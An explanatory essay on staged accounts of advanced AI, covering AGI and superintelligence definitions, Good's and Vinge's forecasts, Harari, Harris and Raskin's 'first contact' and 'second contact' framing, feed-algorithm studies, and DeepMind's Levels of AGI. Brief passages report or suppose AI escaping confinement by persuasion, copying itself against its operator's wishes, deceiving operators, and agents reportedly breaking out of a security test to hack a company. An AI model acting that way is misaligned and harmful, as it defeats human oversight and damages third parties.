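# Staged accounts of the arrival of advanced AI: first contact, second contact and the milestones after them

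## What is a staged account of AI's arrival, and what is it made of?

A staged account of the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) divides its development into periods, each with its own abilities, risks and tasks. A familiar version runs from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, through human-level AI to superintelligence. Other versions count society's encounters with AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, for example, describe a "first contact" with social-media algorithms and a "second contact" with generative AI. Researchers, companies and governments use such sequences to estimate when each stage will arrive, decide which problems to solve first, and set in advance the point at which a safeguard must be in place.

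A stage is a period of AI development in which, in the writer's view, the main risks and tasks stay roughly the same. A milestone is the event or level of ability that begins a stage. A threshold is a milestone defined in advance so that crossing it triggers an action. People disagree about whether AI development really falls into stages, but analyzing the accounts doesn't require settling that.

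### The basic terms

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. A machine can also be far better than people at some kinds of work and much worse at others. Writers therefore specify whose level they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the median person. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can, without help, perform essentially every cognitive task at or above the level of top human experts.

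Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Without that limit, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine would ever qualify.

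Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is a short one. Some writers instead use the word for a single moment. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) applies it to the point where machines overtake people.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more. Aguirre sorts its forms by speed. In the slowest, success brings investment and better hardware over years. Researchers with AI assistance produce a new model in one or two years, while AI systems generate training data for their successors over months and write their own software tools in days or weeks. In the last form, AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, on an unknown timescale. In March 2025 Aguirre listed this form as not yet possible but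 regarded several of the slower ones as well under way.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Aguirre breaks it into finding out what people want, building systems that regularly act accordingly, and building systems that hold to those wants rather than merely behaving as if they did. The last is the hardest to check, because both kinds of system can behave the same way in tests. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot that gives bad advice is misaligned, but its operator can switch it off, while a system that does what its makers intend might still be impossible for anyone else to stop.

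### Five components

A staged account has five parts, though writers often leave one or two unstated. Written out for the sequence narrow AI, human-level AI, superintelligence, they look like this:

1. A quantity to track: how many cognitive tasks a machine can do, and how well, compared with people.
2. Cut points on that quantity: one where the machine does most such tasks about as well as a person, another where it far outdoes people at nearly all of them.
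3. A claim about order: narrow AI comes first, then human-level AI, then superintelligence.
4. A claim about duration: narrow AI lasts for decades, while the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes much less time.
5. A claim about consequences: narrow AI changes particular jobs, human-level AI can replace people in most mental work, and superintelligence may be beyond anyone's power to stop.

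The quantity has a formal version. Genewein and colleagues take their bearings from the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle present. In symbols,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over the tasks, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that the agent can expect on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it gives a clear picture of what a stage is on this view. Each system has one number, the numbers form a continuum, and a stage is an interval that somebody has marked out on it. Genewein and colleagues accordingly see no need to say exactly where AGI and ASI begin, as long as the distance between them is large.

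Stages can be defined by more than ability. Aguirre tracks autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it covers) and intelligence (how well it does them), and he sees the danger in systems where all three are high. Another measure is the share of some kind of work that machines do, and Genewein and colleagues recommend measuring how much AI contributes to AI research and how far people remain involved. A milestone can also be financial. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

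The choice can determine which changes an account includes. If AI systems stopped gaining new abilities tomorrow, an account that tracked only ability would have no further stages. Yet Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, computing becomes about a million times cheaper in a decade, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect it to reach job markets, education and politics even if the best systems get no better.

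Staged accounts draw the lines between stages in different places, so two people could agree on everything a machine can do and still place it a whole stage apart. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane class the generative AI of 2025 as narrow, so for them the first stage had not ended. Aguirre, writing in the same year, lists the chatbots o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples of "weak" AGI. His label fits better because, as he notes, a system trained to predict text must learn many skills to do it well, and "narrow" is an odd word for something that writes code and analyses images. Aguirre compares what he calls full AGI to a large collection of top experts combined, which is close to what Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence.

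The claim about order holds on a single scale, where a system has to pass the lower mark to reach the higher one, but real systems have uneven abilities. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at anything else, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks on the day it qualifies. "Human level" may then describe an average that doesn't match any system's level in any particular skill. A system could also improve so quickly that it passes both marks before anyone has measured the first.

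How long a stage lasts depends on how inputs such as computing power turn into abilities. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. They cannot say how much ability a tenfold increase in effective computing power adds. Progress is steady if each new step in ability needs ten times the computing power of the last, but exponential if ability grows in proportion to computing power. Recursive self-improvement could make it faster still. The middle stage could therefore be long or very short with the same growth in inputs.

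People care about the other parts of a staged account because of the consequences it predicts. Aguirre describes AI at roughly the average human level as a smart but limited temporary worker, whose arrival has gone fairly smoothly. At expert level, a system does independent work that people can rely on. Full AGI could run a company, and dealing with superintelligence would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilization. These predictions about society need their own evidence, because a benchmark score can show that a system has reached a given level of ability but isn't evidence that the predicted effects will follow.

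### Turing, Good and Vinge

The idea is about as old as electronic computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but he gave no date. In another warning from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he considered the possibility that a machine might think better than its makers. Even if people kept such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he wrote, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. Turing had therefore already described a cut point (machines that think better than people) and two possible consequences, in which people either lose control or keep it.

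The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

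Good's argument works only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to get, a premise he did not state. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds a fraction $r$ of the gain before it. If $r$ is a half, the gains sum to two units and ability levels off. If $r$ is one or more, the gains grow without limit. Good's definition does not fix the value of $r$. He nevertheless thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early, a view that most people who quote him today do not share.

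The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put firmer dates on the sequence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the middle stage to be very short, arguing that if machines can equal people at all, there is little doubt that people can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards.

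Vinge also divided the last stage in two. "Weak superhumanity" meant a mind like a human one that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind, which he illustrated by suggesting that a thousand years of very fast dog thought might never add up to one human insight. He called the arrival of superhuman minds the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". This cut point is unusual because it marks where the forecaster has to stop. Vinge also thought that computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology might produce superhuman intelligence before a human-level machine existed, in which case the middle stage of the familiar sequence would never occur.

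### What people use stages for

The first use of a staged account is forecasting. Vinge's account works fairly well for this because he gave a range of years and said that, if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. A forecast needs a cut point that different observers would recognise in the same year. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane collect predictions for AGI that run from 2026 to 2050 or later, and they suspect part of the spread comes from disagreement over what AGI is. If a survey collects only dates, its results can't separate that disagreement from disagreement over when AGI will arrive.

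A second use of staged accounts is to put problems in order. The order matters more than the dates, because people will be unprepared for a problem that arrives a stage earlier than the account places it. Good's condition of docility implies that the first ultraintelligent machine must already be controllable, after which it can advise on controlling the rest. Vinge was more pessimistic and thought that physically confining a superhuman mind was impractical, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He also doubted that built-in rules would survive competition from machines without them. On his view, whatever influence people have lies in the conditions they set beforehand.

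The third purpose of a staged account is to trigger action. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to demand guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most capable systems. He grants that his categories are points on continuous spectra, but defends naming them because he thinks they correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society. A trigger has to be something people can detect while there is still time to act, so "the moment people lose control" would be useless as one, however important the event.

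All three uses suggest that a cut point is worth including only if what someone should do changes there. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, is a poor cut point by this standard. Aguirre notes that language models now routinely pass some forms of it, yet it is hard to name anything that a government or a laboratory should have started doing on the day they first did. A much better cut point would be the level at which a system can copy itself to other computers against its operator's wishes, because security arrangements that were adequate before would no longer be enough. A cut point can also matter to some actors and not to others. The $100 billion mark, if the leaked documents are accurate, was a real cut point for the two companies whose contract contained it, but it gave a safety regulator no reason to act.

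## What do "first contact" and "second contact" with AI mean?

Harari, Harris and Raskin use "first contact" to mean society's meeting with the AI that selects what people see on social media, and "second contact" to mean its meeting with generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound and code. The stages are based on the part machines play in culture, and the second begins when machines go from sorting what people have made to making things themselves. Neither stage depends on human-level ability. A feed-ranking system does one narrow job and a language model does many jobs unevenly, but both can be assigned to a stage without comparing them with a person.

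Both phrases reached a wide public in March 2023. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigned for years against the way social networks compete for attention. Harris told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people inside AI companies phoned him in January 2023 to warn that a big jump in ability was coming and that competition between the companies was out of control. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they heard into a talk, "The AI Dilemma". *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) brought the idea to readers of the New York Times on 24 March.

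### Curation and creation

A social network has far more posts on hand than anyone could read, so its software puts them in order. For each post the software estimates how likely a given user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{k} w_k \, P_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, $P_k(u,i)$ is the estimated probability that the user will respond in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company chose for that response. Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The AI in first contact is only this kind of ranking system. Harris and Raskin told their audience that every swipe on TikTok prompts a supercomputer to find whatever will keep that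 person scrolling.

Generative models also work by prediction, but they predict content, while a feed predicts reactions to it. Raskin explained in the talk that a language model learns by guessing the missing words in a sentence or the words that come next. The same method works on images, sounds and DNA once researchers cut them into small pieces. After 2017, branches of AI that used to have separate textbooks began to share one design, the transformer, so an improvement in one branch could help all the others. Raskin offered "curation AI" and "creation AI" as an easy way to remember the two contacts. In *The death of consensus reality*, Belshaw quotes him using "curation AI" again at the BrainMind Summit, where he blamed curation for polarization and a mental health crisis.

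Harari and colleagues expect creation to matter more than curation because laws, money, religions and computer programs all consist of language or depend on it. A machine that can produce language well can therefore influence any of them, whereas a feed could only choose among stories people had already written. They ask what life would be like if nonhuman intelligence wrote a large share of the stories, laws and policies, and suggest that by 2028 people might no longer run the US presidential race.

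The date of second contact is imprecise. In the talk, Harris connected it with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The essay discussed large language models in general and called for caution with systems at least as powerful as GPT-4, and by 2025 Harris was using ChatGPT as the example. These products were released over almost three years. That imprecision is natural when the stages describe society's encounters with AI, because society has hardly encountered a model that only some programmers use. But a date this imprecise means second contact can't serve as a threshold. First contact also continued after second contact began. The feeds still run, and in September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, where software both made the clips and decided who saw them.

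Harris and Raskin kept human-level AI out of the talk. Raskin told the audience that takeoff was a real concern but not what they had come to discuss. They wanted to show that the AI of early 2023 was already dangerous to a functioning society.

Holden Karnofsky uses "first contact" for a much later event. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he lists the "first contact problem" among several reasons why a reassuring safety test might mislead people. Even if tomorrow's roughly human-like AI systems are safe, people would still have no experience of systems far beyond human ability, and Karnofsky compares preparing for those with preparing to meet extraterrestrials. No writer appears to have published a version in which the first human-level systems are first contact and their successors are second contact, so reading the pair that way adds a meaning that Harari,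 Harris and Raskin did not give it.

### From "first contact" to "baby AI"

Harris has since moved away from his own terms. In November 2025 he said that he and Raskin "used to call" the AI behind social media humanity's first contact, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). In the spring of 2026 he described social media to Hagens as "a little baby AI", and he used the same image in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

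The new image changes the claim a little, because "baby AI" suggests that feeds and chatbots are the same kind of thing at different ages. Yet in the November interview Harris also called generative AI "a totally different beast", because it works with language. His argument depends on the two technologies being similar enough for the history of social media to be a guide to ChatGPT, but different enough to give a reason to expect something worse.

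His focus has also shifted. By late 2025 he was telling listeners that the companies' real goal was AGI, by which he meant AI that can do all the mental work people do for pay, and that they hoped to get there by automating AI research. He had taken this less seriously before, and told Sam Harris that at a conference in about 2015 he was frustrated with people who worried about future AI while ignoring the runaway system already on everyone's phone. He now says later progress proved him wrong.

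By September 2026, Harris was drawing a different line. In an NBC interview reported in The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), he separated controllable tools that help with tasks such as research from autonomous systems that would be dangerous whichever country built them first. He still compared the risk of AI with that of social media, but thought it far more serious. The terms from 2023 can't mark the difference that now worries him most, because generative AI falls on both sides of the new line. A chatbot that drafts a letter and an agent that breaks into another company's servers both belong to second contact.

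### The argument from a lost first contact

The two contacts were always part of an argument for acting early. "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost," Harari and colleagues write, and they add that people cannot afford to lose again. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The simple AI behind social media did serious harm.
2. It did so because companies earned money from attention and raced each other to capture it.
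3. Nobody repaired the damage, because institutions had become entangled with the product.
4. Commercial incentives and races drive generative AI too.
5. Generative AI is more capable, so it can do more damage.
6. Society should therefore set the terms for generative AI before becoming dependent on it.

Harris and Raskin based the parts about racing on three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. For example, mass-produced cameras led the lawyer Louis Brandeis to work out a right to privacy. The second is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that if the competitors don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because none of them can stop it by dropping out.

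One attraction of the argument is that it doesn't require AI to reach human level, so someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can accept every step. Its main weakness is that the evidence comes from a single case, so the argument depends heavily on what effects social media actually had.

### Did the feeds do serious harm?

Harari and colleagues write that the AI behind social media increased polarization, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy". As evidence, they link to two Wall Street Journal reports on internal Facebook documents, one about division and one about teenage girls on Instagram, and to a poll in which 61% of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden hadn't won fairly in 2020. The documents show that people inside the company were worried, and the poll measures a false belief that many politicians and broadcasters were also promoting. Neither can isolate the effect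 of the ranking software, because that takes an experiment.

The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues, a team of academics who worked with researchers at Meta, recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. For three months, they gave a randomly chosen part of each group a feed in reverse chronological order, while the others kept the usual ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, though they saw less incivility on Facebook. The chronological feed had no statistically significant effect on their polarization or political knowledge. In the same period, Nyhan and colleagues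 cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) also reports no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which the algorithm makes people hate each other and removing it makes them stop. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to hold back misinformation. The people who kept the "usual" feed were therefore using a milder one than normal, and the comparison might have come out differently in a quieter year.

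Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help. Their browser extension reordered people's feeds as the page loaded, using a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, some of the 1,256 participants saw fewer such posts than usual and others saw more. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about two points in the second. The effect was small, but the study was short. The experiment also blurs the line between first and second contact, since a generative model did the curating.

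The two findings are compatible. Guess and colleagues replaced one feed with another that was better in some respects and worse in others, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only one part of the feed. What the software promotes seems to matter more than whether it ranks content at all.

A later study of X suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off may do so little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative views on several political questions, but those who moved the other way did not shift back. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was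 switched off. If this is typical, an experiment that removes ranking from people who have used it for a decade will understate its effect on them.

There is a deeper limit on all such studies. Suppose that a person's hostility to the other party, $y_i$, depends both on how divisive that person's own feed is, $x_i$, and on how divisive feeds are across the country, $\bar{x}$:

$$y_i = a\,x_i + b\,\bar{x}$$

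The second term covers everything that reaches people by other routes. Newspapers write headlines that will spread, politicians learn which insults get shared, and people who have never opened the app hear the result over dinner. An experiment on a few thousand users changes $x_i$ but leaves $\bar{x}$ almost unchanged, so it can measure $a$ but not $b$, however large $b$ is. In addition, the trials on these feeds enrolled adults, so they can't settle what happens to a girl who gets Instagram at twelve.

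Researchers can use natural experiments to study longer and wider effects, and the results are mixed. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. This counts against the view that feeds were the main cause. The evidence of harm to mental health is firmer. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered rollout to show that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived at their college. But this is not evidence that AI caused the harm, because Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed in those years. Students were comparing themselves with their friends' profiles,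 and no AI was choosing the profiles for them.

The claim that "humanity lost" goes well beyond the evidence. Feed ranking can slightly change people's feelings and opinions over days or weeks, but its effects on whole societies over years are unknown. In 2026 Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that "literally everything" he and his colleagues had predicted about social media had happened. Many of those things did happen, but it is unclear how many the feeds caused.

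Even someone who suspects that social media feeds turned out to be mostly harmless has a fair reason to study generative AI early. Billions of people were using the feeds before anyone outside the companies had run a proper experiment on them, and the first large experiments came more than a decade after Facebook began ranking posts.

### The ten-percent figure

The essay also cites a survey result that people still repeat. Harari and colleagues say that in a 2022 survey of over 700 researchers about AI risk, half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, at 10% or more. They ask readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a crash at 10%.

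The survey exists, but far fewer people answered the relevant question than the sentence suggests. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Not everyone was asked every question. The 10% median comes from a question about people failing to control advanced AI, which only 162 respondents answered, so "half" means about 80 people. A broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, had a median of 5%. One route to extinction can't be more probable than all routes together, so part of the gap must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. In their talk, Harris and Raskin matched the figure to the right question by referring to "our inability to control AI", although they left out disempowerment. The essay pairs the figure with wording closer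 to the broader question.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), has since found roughly similar results. Between 38% and 51% of its 2,778 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This suggests that a large minority of AI researchers, perhaps half, take the possibility seriously. The comparison with a plane is still poor, because aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and accident records, and nobody has such records for an AI more capable than people. The argument from first contact also doesn't depend on these figures, because it concerns harms short of extinction.

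### Incentives, races and who runs them

Competition between companies, one of the causes that Harris and Raskin blame for social media's failures, clearly applies to generative AI too. Fortune (2026) quotes Harris on a competitive logic that pushes every company to take shortcuts and care less about safety, and adds that AI companies in the United States operate with minimal regulation. His favourite example is from social media. A video app that drops autoplay will lose viewers to one that keeps it, so each company keeps the feature even if all of them would be content to see it go. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that changing this would take a rule or policy covering everyone.

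The incentives are less similar. A social network funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, while a chatbot sold for a flat monthly fee costs its owner more the longer a customer talks to it. Tristan Harris's reply, in effect, is that companies are still competing, but with a different goal. He told Sam Harris that they now compete to make people emotionally dependent on chatbots. He traced job losses and the unauthorized use of other people's work to the same arms race, which he called "the only story that matters".

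Soon after the original presentation, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) objected in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* that the speakers could discuss the race dynamic without discussing political economy, meaning who owns the technology and how ownership and law shape what its owners do with it. It's a good objection, because the three rules make it sound as though any powerful technology sets off a race by its nature. Companies race under particular conditions, such as investors who will fund years of losses for a chance at dominating a market, and courts that rarely hold software makers liable for harm. Different conditions could produce a slower race, or a race to offer something better. The omission also affects the remedy. If powerful technology sets off a race by its nature, the obvious solution is for the leading companies to coordinate, which a critic of concentrated ownership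 might consider a cartel.

Harris does not seem to have answered Carrigan, though some of what he said in 2026 bears on the point. He told Hagens that five or six companies could end up collecting the wages that employers now pay to people, and asked how anyone would keep such wealth in check. That is a question of political economy, though he doesn't use the phrase. He still says more about how the race will affect ownership than about how ownership created the race. Carrigan's objection improves Harris's explanation but doesn't refute his conclusion. A company's influence over lawmakers tends to grow with its revenue, which gives people another reason to write the rules early.

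### Acting before dependence

According to the essay, nobody fixed social media because it had become entangled with the rest of society. In the talk, Harris said, for example, that a teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account is socially excluded, that journalists need Twitter to promote their work, and that politicians campaign through the same services. A government that restricts such a product also disrupts everything that relies on it. Harari and colleagues conclude that the time to deal with generative AI is before politics, the economy and daily life depend on it.

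Events since then have partly contradicted the claim that entanglement prevents correction. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media* (2026), social-media companies are paying huge sums and facing thousands of lawsuits over harm to young users, and governments around the world are working to restrict minors' access. This correction is happening even though people depend on these services as much as they did in 2023, but it is very late and covers children more than anyone else. Harris would want much more. He opened his conversation with Hagens by joking that a gigantic lawsuit had forced every platform to change its design and pay for local news, so he had closed his organization because its work was done. Entanglement seems to make reform slow and partial, so there is still reason to start early.

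The founder of Google's trust and safety team, whose warning prompted that report, thinks the industry is repeating the mistakes of the social-media era with AI. The new systems are more capable than the ones that rank social-media feeds. In the 2023 talk Raskin showed that a GPT model could find a weakness in a piece of code and write a program to exploit it. By November 2025 Harris was citing AI that had found 15 previously unexploited vulnerabilities in open-source software. The following summer, The Indian Express recounts, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Yet greater ability doesn't necessarily mean more of the harm that people associate with feeds. A ranking system has very little ability and got its influence by making small choices for billions of people every day. A break-in by autonomous agents has different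 causes, and experience with feeds may or may not help anyone prepare for it.

Acting early also has a drawback that the essay passes over. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Harari and colleagues concentrate on the difficulty of changing it late. But a government that had tried to regulate Facebook in 2006 would have had to guess at the harms, and might well have written rules about strangers contacting teenagers but none about ranking. This is probably why Harari and colleagues make a modest main request. They ask for time for institutions to catch up, and propose that companies should not spread systems like GPT-4 faster than cultures can safely absorb them. They compare this with the safety checks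 that drug companies must pass before selling a medicine.

They do not say how anyone would know that the moment had passed. Harris points out that Instagram took about two years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. He also says AI writes 70 to 90 percent of the code at today's AI laboratories. If those figures are right, some kinds of work were deeply entangled with generative AI within three years of the essay, while institutions such as courts and elections were presumably less so. It makes more sense to think of a separate deadline for each institution. Harris evidently doesn't think all of them have passed, since he was still asking for limits in September 2026.

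### What "contact" implies

"First contact" is a phrase from anthropology and science fiction, where it means a meeting between two peoples who knew nothing of each other. Harari and colleagues rely on it heavily, and near the end of their essay they write, "We have summoned an alien intelligence." The word "contact" implies that there are two parties, that one comes from outside, that they meet at a particular time, and that one may overpower the other.

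The comparison works best for describing how little people understand AI. Engineers wrote most earlier software line by line, but a large language model is trained, and Harris likes to say that companies grow it without knowing beforehand what it will be able to do. He gives the example of a model that learned to answer questions in Farsi although nobody had set out to teach it that. Philosophers and forecasters use similar comparisons for more advanced AI. In his essay series on AI and "otherness", Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that AGI is frightening because it would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He finds the argument useful but says it's very far from airtight.

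The comparison is weakest for social media, where the essay relies on it most. People set the goal of a feed. Managers chose engagement, engineers turned it into weights, and the software did what they had asked. In November 2025 Harris described it as a misaligned AI that "went rogue". It was misaligned with what was good for users, but it did what its owners wanted, and they could change it when they chose to. Meta showed this in 2020, when it used emergency measures to make its feeds milder for an election, which it could not have done if people had lost control of them.

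The claim that humanity lost also raises the question of who won. When a ranking system keeps someone awake until two in the morning, the system's owner benefits, not the system itself, and so do the advertisers and a fair number of politicians. The language of contact includes all these people in the "humanity" that lost, together with the teenagers. The objection to grouping them this way is another form of Carrigan's complaint.

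Harris himself complained in April 2026 that people think of technology as something that "just lands" and can't be helped, when "there are human beings making choices". When he worked at Google, a colleague on the Gmail team casually suggested making phones buzz for every new email, and Harris realized that this could interrupt dinners all over the world. His remedies, such as a ban on autoplaying video, are also directed at people, and the essay's word "summoned" implies that somebody did the summoning. But a reader who remembers only the aliens is likely to think about defence, even though the companies concerned can be identified and a government could tell them what they may release.

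## How do capability scales define human-level AI and what lies beyond it?

A capability scale compares machines with people, which Harari, Harris and Raskin did not need to do to distinguish first contact from second contact. The scale's designers have to decide which people a machine must match, at which tasks, and at how many tasks. These decisions largely determine when AI counts as "human-level".

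### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", grade AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality has only two values. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above ordinary software, there are five levels of performance:

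| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
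| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much harder to meet for rare skills. A model that programs better than 99 percent of all adults might still be worse than most programmers.

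A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Let $T$ be the set of tasks, and let $p_t$ be the percentage of skilled adults that the system outperforms at task $t$. The system reaches the level with cutoff $c$ if

$$\frac{|\{t \in T : p_t \ge c\}|}{|T|} \ge q$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks that it has to pass. Morris and colleagues give values for $c$ but leave $T$ and $q$ open. They expect $q$ to be very high but probably below 1, since people have gaps in their abilities too, and they don't propose a benchmark. So a system that matches the median skilled adult at 80% of tasks is Competent if $q$ is 0.75 but only Emerging if $q$ is 0.9.

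The levels are meant to work like the levels of driving automation, which give carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary. Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and Morris and colleagues thought it might bring rapid social change. At the Expert level, machines become good enough to replace workers in more and more industries. Human extinction is a concern mostly at the top two levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them. Below Expert, most of the danger probably comes from how people use AI. These differences are a good reason to have several levels, but they don't explain why one boundary should be at the 90th percentile and not the 80th.

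Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. It runs from 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. The recommender systems of "first contact" are consultants on this scale, and the risks listed for consultants include radicalization and targeted manipulation. Morris and colleagues predicted that full autonomy would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By 2026 companies were selling agents, although no general system had clearly reached even the Expert level of ability. This doesn't necessarily refute the prediction, because a level-5 agent must act as its users intend without constant supervision and consult them when it should, which today's agents don't reliably do.

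The two-way split between narrow and general is the crudest part of the scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it in 2025 and instead proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to its levels, replaces the single rating with a profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give a machine and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then calculate the percentage of people the machine outperforms in each faculty.

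The comparison group has also changed. The 2023 levels compare a system with people skilled at each task, while Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This standard is lower for specialized work, so a system could score above the sample's median in all ten faculties and still not reach the 2023 Competent level.

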